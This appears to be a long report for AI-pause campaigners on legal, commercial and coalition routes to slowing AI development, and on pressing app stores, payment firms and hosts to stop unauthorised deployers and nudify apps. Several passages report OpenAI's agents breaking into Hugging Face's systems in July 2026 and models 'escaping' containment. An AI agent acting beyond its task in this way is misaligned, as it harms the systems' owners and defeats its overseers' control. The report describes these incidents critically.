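A developer can carry on despite an insurance exclusion and pay for any damage itself, which is easy for a company with Anthropic's cash. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, about 1% of the cash it held a year later, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

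Insurers might have more influence over the directors personally, because many directors would hesitate to serve without cover for lawsuits against them. If an insurer refused to cover claims arising from recursive self-improvement, the directors would have a strong reason to ask how the company was controlling it. Such an exclusion would be unusually precise, but the insurer would have to understand the research well enough to define it.

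### Who can sue

A judge can order a company to stop a specific activity, and can fine or jail people who disobey. Customers and shareholders have no comparable power. But a campaigner first has to get a court to hear the case.

To sue in US federal court, plaintiffs need **standing**, which means showing that they have suffered a concrete injury or soon will, that the defendant is responsible, and that the court can remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and rejected a claim that rested on a chain of guesses. A claim that the next model will escape and cause a disaster also rests on a chain of guesses, even if each guess is reasonable.

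In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled against them in 2010, partly because their fear was too speculative to give them standing.

The activist Jeremy Rifkin had more success in court in 1984. Scientists at the University of California planned to spray potato plants with genetically modified bacteria that might protect them from frost. A federal judge blocked the experiment because the National Institutes of Health had approved it without properly studying its environmental effects. An appeals court agreed, and the first outdoor tests of the bacteria did not take place until 1987.

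Rifkin only had to show that a government agency had skipped a step required by law, not that the bacteria were dangerous. Opponents of a training run can't make that argument because American developers don't need federal approval to start one. A licensing law would let campaigners challenge the licence, even if the regulator was reluctant to refuse it.

An **injunction** is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue one within days in an emergency, while a full case can take years. To get one before trial, plaintiffs generally have to show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm money can't repair, and that an order would be fair and in the public interest.

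### Lawsuits against particular models

Some plaintiffs have asked courts to order the removal of a model. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copying its articles and asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models trained on them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in spring 2025 for its own reasons, while the case was still unresolved. When a case takes years to decide, an order would have to cover newer models as well to affect more than an old one.

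American law does allow such an order. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. The authors' settlement with Anthropic was milder, requiring the company to destroy the pirated files but letting it keep its models. Anthropic made a first payment of $450m in August 2026, according to AllMind.

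Plaintiffs can also ask for changes to a product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They asked for damages and for a court order making OpenAI verify users' ages and end conversations about methods of self-harm. The parents clearly have an injury, and a judge could check whether OpenAI had complied with the order.

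Hugging Face could also easily have shown an injury after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It could have asked for a court order against further tests of that kind until OpenAI could contain them. The public had a strong interest in the same precautions, but a member of the public would have had much more difficulty getting a court to hear a case.

No court appears to have stopped a frontier training run. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can help campaigners if it gets far enough that the company has to hand over documents.

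### The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI was unusually exposed to legal pressure because a charity controlled it. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end that control and make the charity mainly a wealthy shareholder. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, was already suing over its move away from its nonprofit origins. He asked a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the change. She refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial on part of the case.

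Campaigners also appealed to state attorneys general, who supervise charities and so don't have to prove that they were harmed themselves before they intervene. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Two weeks later, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge.

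The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025, before Musk's case went to trial. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept control. California secured the power of the foundation's safety committee to halt a release.

Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms are stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the Foundation mostly giving out grants. She also warns that outsiders can't easily judge how well the company governs itself, because it has to publish so little.

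This is the best result campaigners have had from any of the legal routes. Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure, so Not For Private Gain can't take all the credit. The campaign won the Foundation a power to halt, but any halt still depends on the Foundation using it. The result would be hard to repeat at Google, Meta or Anthropic, where no charity controls the company and an attorney general has no similar transaction to approve.

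### Opposition to data centres

Local opponents of data centres have been more successful at stopping construction than AI safety campaigners have been at stopping AI research. The local opponents mostly worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Their aims overlap with those of a pause campaign only because frontier developers need data centres.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64bn of American data-centre projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which only $18bn was blocked outright. It counted another $98bn blocked or delayed from late March to June 2025. Heatmap, a news organisation that covers energy, counted only projects that developers cancelled after local opposition, and found at least 25 in 2025, about four times as many as the year before.

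The dollar figures probably make the opposition look more powerful than it is. Data Center Watch drew on public sources and counted the full announced value of each project, even if the delay was short. Announced values can be too high, and a delayed project may also be waiting for a power connection or a tenant. Cancellations are better evidence, but a developer that cancels one site may build on another.

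In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre linked to Amazon. The decision protected the city's water supply but did not stop the data centre. The developer then went ahead with plans for the same land outside the city limits, using a design that needed less water.

Councils and planning boards decide most of these cases, but residents can also sue. People who live beside a proposed site can usually show that it would affect them personally, so they can get into court far more easily than someone who objects to what the computers will do.

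Construction delays limit a developer's future computing power but don't slow training runs already under way, which use chips that are already in place. Suppose a developer has data centres that draw 4 gigawatts of electricity and expects to open two more next year, each drawing 1 gigawatt. If residents delay one of them by a year, the developer will have 5 gigawatts instead of 6, or 17% less than it planned. It can still start a training run that needs 1 gigawatt, but it will have less left for customers and experiments.

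Residents could affect a current training run by challenging the power supply of a working data centre. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines without permits at the site where it trains its Grok models. In June 2025, the civil rights group NAACP threatened to sue over the pollution. Less than a month later, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. A judge might have ordered xAI to switch the turbines off, but the county resolved part of the dispute by making those 15 legal.

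Sustained opposition in the United States may also lead companies to build data centres abroad. OpenAI and its partners are already planning a very large site in Abu Dhabi. A delay gives safety researchers and legislators more time, but campaigners would gain little if the same computers were installed in a country with weaker oversight.

### Which routes are fastest and most precise

| Route | Who must act | Soonest likely effect | Rank for speed | Rank for precision |
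|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large business customers** | Purchasing managers | Weeks | 1 | 2 |
| **Consumers** | Hundreds of thousands of subscribers, at least | Weeks to months | 2 | 5 |
| **Courts and attorneys general** | A judge or state official | Days in an emergency, usually months or years | 3 | 1 |
| **Insurers** | Underwriters | The next renewal, up to a year away | 4 | 3 |
| **Shareholders** | Founders, where they control the vote | A year or more | 5 | 4 |
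| **Data-centre sites** | Councils and planning boards | Years | 6 | 6 |

Courts rank first for precision because a judge can issue and enforce an injunction against a particular training run. They rank only third for speed because campaigners will rarely qualify for an emergency order. Insurers and shareholders can also target a specific activity, but a company can continue without insurance, and founders can vote down a shareholder resolution.

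Consumer pressure ranks low for precision because a company can't tell from a cancelled subscription what the customer wants it to change. QuitGPT's supporters had at least three different complaints, and OpenAI could not have told from its sales figures which one mattered most. Pressure on data-centre sites ranks last because the same building can be used to train a dangerous model or to help students with homework.

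Large business customers are usually the best place to start for a campaign that wants to stop an activity within a month. Only a few people have to agree, and they can set their own conditions. They are most likely to listen just after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, when they are worried about their own data.

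## Building coalitions and facing the industry's counter-campaign

Groups in a coalition campaign together while keeping their own members, money and leaders. Few groups that can organise a march also know the managers who buy from AI companies, so it helps to have partners who reach different people whose cooperation a company or government needs. A nurses' union can talk to hospitals that buy AI systems, while an AI safety group may have friends inside the companies that make them. Partners also add numbers, and a chief executive can't so easily dismiss a demand as one subculture's obsession when unions and churches make it too.

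A larger coalition usually makes a vaguer demand. Suppose each partner has a 90% chance of accepting any specific proposal. Two partners will both accept it 81% of the time, but 22 partners will all accept it only about 10% of the time. Groups that join a coalition tend to agree already, so the real odds are better, but organisers still have a strong reason to choose words that nobody will object to. Larger coalitions also take longer to decide. If 22 organisations each have to approve a statement, they may publish it after reporters have moved on to another story.

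Partners can fall out over tone even when they share a goal. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI broke with PauseAI US, an independent group, over personal attacks on people at AI companies. It argued that campaigners would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". Several readers disagreed, and one called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence.

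### The London march

Campaigners against AI have often belonged to one of two camps, one worried mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause and the other about harm that existing systems already do. PauseAI belongs to the first. Pull the Plug, which organised the London march of February 2026 with PauseAI, is closer to the second. Frieda Lurken, who helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

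PauseAI wants a global pause, with an international agency to decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. Pull the Plug, which says it isn't anti-AI, wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI.

On the day, Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down", which both groups could accept. The organisers were open about the remaining differences. They gave the microphone to people with different complaints, and afterwards held an assembly where marchers discussed their fears in small groups. One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

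The partnership brought in new people. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated the week's AI news, but the marchers Transformer asked hadn't been following it. Many came because of data centres, water or the copying of artists' work.

The two groups' aims could still conflict. If an assembly of ordinary people listened to experts and voted to let training continue under certain conditions, Pull the Plug would have got what it asked for, but PauseAI would not.

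They also disagree about tactics. Pull the Plug interrupts industry events, and some of its activists came from climate groups that blocked roads. Formosa Deportiva reports that Fournes calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets companies portray campaigners as criminals. Each group has since organised its own London march, though Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invites any organisation worried about AI to join its next one.

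### The "Freeze AI Now" walkout

Irreplaceable assembled a much larger coalition for its American walkout on 20 October 2026. By 16 October, its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Stop the AI Race, but not PauseAI.

Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". It wants Americans to decide how and where AI is used, the economy to work for everyone, and nobody to develop systems that threaten human existence. According to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, the organisers want the freeze on new development to last until the public has more say over the technology, a share of its economic benefits and stronger protection from its dangers.

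That list of topics is clear, but it doesn't specify how large the share must be or who decides whether the protection is strong enough. It also doesn't define "new development", which could mean anything from a frontier training run to a school's homework app.

The partners' own campaigns, which Humans in Control, Public Citizen and Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* describe, show how far apart they are:

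| Partner | What it wants to stop or change | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop the AI Race** | Frontier model development, if all the major companies stop | Chief executives |
| **Humans in Control** | The building of AI that people can't control | Governments, through a verifiable international agreement |
| **National Nurses United** | The use of untested AI on patients | Regulators and hospitals |
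| **Food & Water Watch** | The construction of data centres | State legislatures |

Local organisers added their own demands and concerns. Those in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. Students at Florida A&M were mainly worried about surveillance. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports.

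"Freeze AI" therefore means different things to different partners, and some laws would divide them. If Congress banned the largest training runs, the AI safety groups would get most of what they want, but Food & Water Watch would still be fighting data centres. If Congress regulated AI in hospitals and limited surveillance, the nurses and the Florida students could claim a victory while training continued as before. The nurses support AI that helps them care for patients, so a strict freeze might stop something they want.

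A politician who wanted to look responsive would probably choose the hospital and surveillance rules, because AI companies would object to them least. The coalition has no public agreement on whether to refuse an offer limited to those rules, and partners whose demands were met would have little reason to keep marching.

Irreplaceable borrows the name of its demand from the nuclear freeze campaign. On its website, it recalls the million people who filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, after which "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account is flattering, since the two governments never adopted the freeze and the United States began putting new missiles into Western Europe in 1983. The two governments did agree in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles.

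The nuclear campaigners also had a more precise demand. They asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, simultaneously and in a way each could verify. Church groups, doctors and town meetings could all endorse that demand and mean the same thing by it. Stop the AI Race's conditional pause is closer to that demand than "Freeze AI Now" is, but it probably appeals less to people who are mainly angry about their electricity bills.

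Fournes thinks a movement needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand to cohere around". Fournes adds that the pause is partly a means of building a large group of people who understand the most serious risks and would support other useful policies. The October walkout may have helped build such a group even if its demand was unclear. The walkout's Boston organisers want it to lead to lasting public involvement in setting limits on AI.

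### The Statement on Superintelligence

A coalition can avoid negotiating over every word if one organisation writes a short demand and then asks others to sign it. The Future of Life Institute did this with its Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks.

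The early signatories had little else in common. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the musician will.i.am also signed. Religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Walter Kim, president of America's National Association of Evangelicals.

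People can support a minimum demand like this for different reasons. A computer scientist may fear losing control of the technology, while an evangelical leader may object to replacing human beings at all. They don't have to endorse each other's views, march together or agree on what to do about data centres. The two conditions also make the statement easier to sign for people who hope superintelligence will be safe one day, because the prohibition could end.

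The statement is more specific than "Freeze AI Now" about what should stop, but it leaves the hardest part for later. Someone would have to decide which training runs count as developing superintelligence rather than a slightly better chatbot, and when scientists had reached a consensus. Bannon and Rice might disagree sharply over who should decide, particularly if it were an international agency.

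Signing also commits people to very little. The institute gained well-known signatories from across American politics, which makes the demand hard to dismiss as partisan, but this did not give it an organisation that could call them all out on strike.

### Leading the Future

The industry has built coalitions of its own. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Super PACs are American political funds that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network has received more than $140m from the industry. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50m in 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25m.

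By 26 October it had spent about $35m on the year's elections. Almost a quarter of that, $8.2m, went on opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Spending on this scale can also discourage other politicians from sponsoring such laws, because they can see that they might be targeted too.

Some of the industry's money supports the other side. Two former members of Congress founded a rival network, Public First. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* describes the network's Public First Action as aligned with Anthropic. Leading the Future and Public First Action together spent $52.6m on seats that were unlikely to change parties. The big AI funds' candidates almost always won, but this is weak evidence that the money decided the results, because the funds often backed candidates who were already ahead.

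Tech workers and unions launched a fund called the Guardrails Alliance in June. In *Guardrails Alliance*, Constantin (2026) puts the fund's money at $5m, less than 4% of what Leading the Future has received.

Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, has tried to influence public debate as well as elections. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to present China's AI progress as a threat, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Two investigators linked Build American AI to an account that posed as an angry opponent of AI. The account posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before someone attacked Sam Altman's home. Build American AI said such accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

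If the link is right, the fake account could have seriously harmed a coalition. Moderate partners leave when they think a movement has become violent, and with a fake account there is no member for them to expel.

OpenAI says it isn't responsible for Leading the Future, but Brockman told staff that the fund "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He said he and his wife had no plans to give more. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants his party to refuse AI money, replied that "the pressure is working". He may be right, though Brockman had already given $25m and did not rule out giving more.

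### A child-safety coalition with one funder

OpenAI also paid for a coalition that looked independent to some of the groups it tried to recruit. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill to protect children from harmful AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, proposed putting similar rules to a public vote. OpenAI responded with its own proposal, and in January 2026 it and Common Sense Media merged the two proposals.

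Several other advocacy groups objected that the compromise would shield AI companies from liability. The sponsors put the vote on hold and turned to the state legislature, with support from the newly formed Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10m and was the coalition's only funder as of April.

In March the coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse a list of priorities. Some said they hadn't known how heavily OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew once they found out. The San Francisco Standard, which reported the dispute, called the priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial".

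Vague wording helped OpenAI's coalition, as it helps campaigners, because organisations could endorse the list without examining who had written it or why. But a group that joins such a coalition lends its reputation to the funder, and legislators may later treat the funder's bill as the one parents want.

### OpenAI's legal demands

NBC News reported that in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home at dinnertime. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

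OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that several groups began opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was coordinating the criticism. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that deputies often deliver them.

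OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, a competitor, was paying its critics. Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog that also received a subpoena, said Musk had not funded them. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill to find that out. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The demands could harm campaign groups even if the company won nothing in court. A group with a handful of staff has to hire lawyers and search its records, and other groups may stay out of a coalition for fear of being subpoenaed. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute.

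### Who the campaigners speak for

Nobody elected the leaders of Irreplaceable or PauseAI, and a few wealthy donors pay for much of the movement. An AI company can fairly ask why it should give up a valuable product to please them. Protesters have made the same objection to the companies. KQED reported that one of their signs at OpenAI's office in October read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

That only shows that neither side has a mandate. Campaigners have a better reply when they ask for a public decision, as Pull the Plug does with its assemblies, instead of claiming to know what the public would decide. People can march or cancel a subscription without a mandate, but they need one if they claim to speak for the public or want the government to impose a halt on everyone.

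Some do make that claim. Stop AI says it "exercises the will of the people" and cites a poll from September 2023. Polls do show broad public support for caution, but the questions differ a good deal:

| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Policy Institute, September 2023** | Whether preventing AI from quickly becoming superhuman "should be an important goal of AI policy" | 76% agreed |
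| **Gallup, spring 2025** | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
| **Pew Research Center, June 2025** | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
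| **Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025** | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Gallup's question is the most useful of these because it states what people would give up. The answers are good evidence that Americans will accept slower progress in return for safety rules. But the question doesn't mention a halt, and people who want rules may be happy for companies to keep training under them. The Future of Life Institute's question comes closer to its own Statement on Superintelligence, but its 64% figure combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never allow it, so it can't support Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

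The 2025 polls came before the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so opinion may have hardened since. More recently, 71% of Americans said they expect AI to cause job losses, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. That helps explain why people joined the October walkout, but people who expect job losses don't necessarily want a freeze.

The complaint about donors is partly right. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), and Pull the Plug's organisers say an anonymous person who works in the AI industry backs their group. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also announced its own advertising campaign of up to $8m in five American states, more than the Guardrails Alliance's whole fund.

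Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* makes the harshest accusation, that Irreplaceable only appears to be a grassroots movement. Protos reports that the organisation was offering organisers $2,000 a week, that it names no donors, and that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The article links both organisations to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded a lot of AI safety work. Protos is openly hostile, but the shared strategist is relevant to anyone deciding whether to join.

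Paying organisers doesn't make a movement fake. Unions pay theirs, and the nurses and students were worried about AI before Irreplaceable got involved. Irreplaceable also says openly that it wants to prevent AI that threatens human existence, so people who come because of data centres can find out what else they are supporting.

Irreplaceable's 22 partners can't find out who is paying for it. The child-safety groups that left OpenAI's coalition did so because they had learned who funded it, and Irreplaceable's partners deserve the same chance to decide. Dependence on a few donors can also restrict what a group says. One commenter on PauseAI's break with its American namesake claims that a major AI safety fund had refused to support advocacy at all, and suspects that PauseAI softened its tone to avoid upsetting donors. More small donations would make such groups less vulnerable, but they are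 hard to raise quickly. PauseAI's British branch costs only about £100,000 a year to run, and in the spring of 2026 it had no money guaranteed beyond June.

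## Stopping someone who runs an AI system without permission

An AI developer has to answer its critics, if only by hiring lobbyists or paying for a friendly coalition. Someone who runs an AI system without permission has usually broken a rule already and may not care what the public thinks. Campaigners can still make progress if this person depends on something that others can take away.

Some unauthorised deployers are staff who break their employer's rules. Researchers at AI companies often work with model versions without the public version's safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could use this access to organise a cyberattack or pass the weights to a foreign government.

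Outsiders may run a model from stolen or open weights. Using open weights is normally lawful, so people who do so are unauthorised only if the licence or the law forbids what they are doing. A firm can also become an unauthorised deployer if it keeps running a system after a court, regulator or new law requires it to stop.

| Deployer | What they depend on | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff breaking their employer's rules** | Access to the model, company computers, a salary, colleagues' help or silence, a professional reputation | The employer, colleagues, journals and conferences |
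| **Outsiders with stolen or open weights** | A place to download the model and its code, chips to run it on | Model and code repositories, cloud hosts; nobody, if they have a copy and their own chips |
| **A firm that continues after a ban** | Customers, payments, advertising, a website or app | Payment processors, app stores, advertising platforms, cloud hosts, domain-name companies |

Real cases can fall between these types. In April 2026 a small group was using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without permission. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group get access. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access to it. The group had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic and its contractor could end this by shutting off access, and anyone who discovered the misuse would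 only have had to tell them.

An AI agent acting on its own has no livelihood or reputation to threaten, so campaigners have to press whoever hosts it. They may not know who that is. For example, the public didn't learn for days that OpenAI's agents were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. If an agent is running on computers it has hacked, the owners of those computers are victims and need a warning.

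### Finding out who is responsible

In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches but concealed "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake sexual images. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an investigator who explained that each newly installed app contacted a server, which decided whether to show that user the harmless version or the explicit one. An app store reviewer could easily see only the harmless version.

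Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined the apps' code and found a list of related apps and domains, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the trail led to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. A registered company is a good lead, but its records may not show who controls it.

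Weaker clues can point to the wrong person. Suppose 1,000 people could have run a system, and a clue such as writing style fits the culprit and 1% of the others. About ten innocent people will also match, so an accusation based on that clue alone has a 1 in 11 chance of being right. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly named a missing student as a suspect, and strangers harassed his family. A false accusation could also get an AI researcher fired, expose the campaign to a defamation suit and prompt the real deployer to hide.

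Campaigners often don't need to know who is running the system, because a cloud host can close an account, and a repository can delete a file, without knowing whose it is. It is safest to send the technical details privately to a company that can check them against its own records, and to leave naming anyone to the police or a court.

### Recording the harm without adding to it

Intermediaries need evidence they can check, such as the service's address, what it did on a given date and which rule it broke. For example, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, ran a test that Apple or Google could repeat in an afternoon. It opened new accounts with both companies and searched their app stores for seven terms. Roughly 40% of the apps that came up could show women nude or scantily clad, according to International Business Times' *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms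 Despite Policy Bans*.

Totals need more care, because a company that wants to dismiss a complaint will look for double counting. News reports said the watchdog's first investigation, in January 2026, had found more than 100 apps. Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies* gives 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, but 38 were in both, so there were 64 different apps.

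Publishing evidence can spread the services and images that campaigners want to stop. An article that names a nudify service also advertises it, and reprinting its images hurts the people in them again. In many countries it is a crime to keep sexual images of children, even as evidence, so people who come across them should report the web address to the police or an official hotline without saving the images.

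Publicising a dangerous open-weight model carries a further risk, because readers who download a copy can keep it even after the repository's host removes the model. Campaigners should ask the host to remove it before they speak publicly, and should leave the link out of any public statement.

### Asking intermediaries to act

Intermediaries are often easier to persuade than the deployer because they lose little by giving in. The apps in the January investigation had earned about $117m over their lifetimes, and Apple and Google take up to 30% of such payments, according to Business Today's *Apple, Google pull ‘nudify’ apps after probe*. Their combined share was therefore $35m at most, which is trivial for either company, and bad publicity about profiting from abuse could easily cost them more.

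Many intermediaries also have rules that campaigners can quote, and asking a company to enforce its own rule is easier than asking it to write a new one. Apple and Google already banned these apps. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe, a payment company, turned away adult businesses but processed payments for sites that people used to make non-consensual AI pornography.

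A deployer can often replace one supplier, so campaigners need to know about the others. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudify services and traces their reliance on GitHub for code, Google for visitors, and Visa and Mastercard for payments. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) adds cloud hosts, domain-name companies and login services. It also quotes a letter that 47 state attorneys general sent to payment companies in 2025, asking them to refuse known sellers of these tools and to look for others.

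Payment companies can quickly change a business, as they did with Civitai, a site for sharing AI models. Civitai operated openly and lawfully, so it is only an analogy for an unauthorised deployer, but some people used its models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Payment processors were already pressing Civitai in early 2025, and it responded by cutting off earnings from content that depicted real people and making that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

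This did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users that card payments would stop on 23 May. An update to *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) adds that the processor left a day early, without warning. On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. *Policy Update* (2025) calls the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

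That is unusually direct evidence of why a company gave in, although 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws. It is less clear that campaigners were responsible, because payment companies have long avoided adult businesses for commercial reasons and may have acted without anyone asking them to.

The ban was also very broad, covering innocent pictures of real people as well as sexual ones. Campaigners who ask a repository to remove open-weight models should expect similar side effects, because other people use the same models for good purposes. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on closed models blocked its work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

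### Going public and going to the authorities

In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images and share them on X. xAI had the right to run Grok, so this case is another analogy to unauthorised deployment, although many of the images were probably illegal. Advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Three US senators made the same request, according to Senator Wyden's office.

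Apple said little in public. It privately told xAI that it would remove Grok from the App Store unless the company stopped the sexualized images, according to a letter Apple later sent to senators (MacRumors, *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). Apple rejected xAI's first update and approved a later one (The Next Web, *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*).

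People could reportedly still get around the new restrictions in April, but heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* says that images no longer appeared on the same scale as before. Apple's threat probably helped, but xAI had also received a cease-and-desist letter from California's attorney general, and Britain was threatening a ban, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Apple.

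Public pressure gave Apple a reason to act, and Apple's private warning let xAI back down without a public defeat. But because the warning was secret, the advocacy groups couldn't tell whether Apple had done anything, or whether it had asked for enough, until the letter came out in April.

A private complaint to the intermediary, with a deadline, is usually the best start. Campaigners can go public if the intermediary misses the deadline, or sooner if people need a warning to protect themselves. But if someone has stolen a model's weights or is preparing an attack, publicity would give them time to make copies or move, so campaigners should first tell the model's owner and the police. An employee who discovers the activity should also check which kinds of report the law protects.

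Officials can back a campaign's request with penalties. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Google suspended all five. Apple removed three and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed from the store, as The Indian Express' *AI ‘nudify’ apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US* reports.

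California punishes companies that knowingly help people create such images, and Chiu argued that Apple and Google had been on notice for nearly a year. Campaigners should therefore keep copies of every complaint they send, because even one the company ignores may later help prove that it knew.

Regulators can be much slower than an app store. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law. If it suspects a breach, Ofcom will first issue a provisional view and give X a chance to respond. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

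### Watching for it to return

Nudify apps kept turning up in the two stores throughout 2026:

| Date | Who looked | What they found | What the stores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | Tech Transparency Project | 64 apps, 38 of them in both stores | Google 31, Apple 25 to 28 |
| **April** | Tech Transparency Project | About 38 apps | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| **July** | San Francisco's city attorney | 13 listings | Google 5, Apple 3 at first |
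| **November** | AI Forensics and WIRED | A network of more than 400 apps and websites | Apple 19; Google had already removed most |

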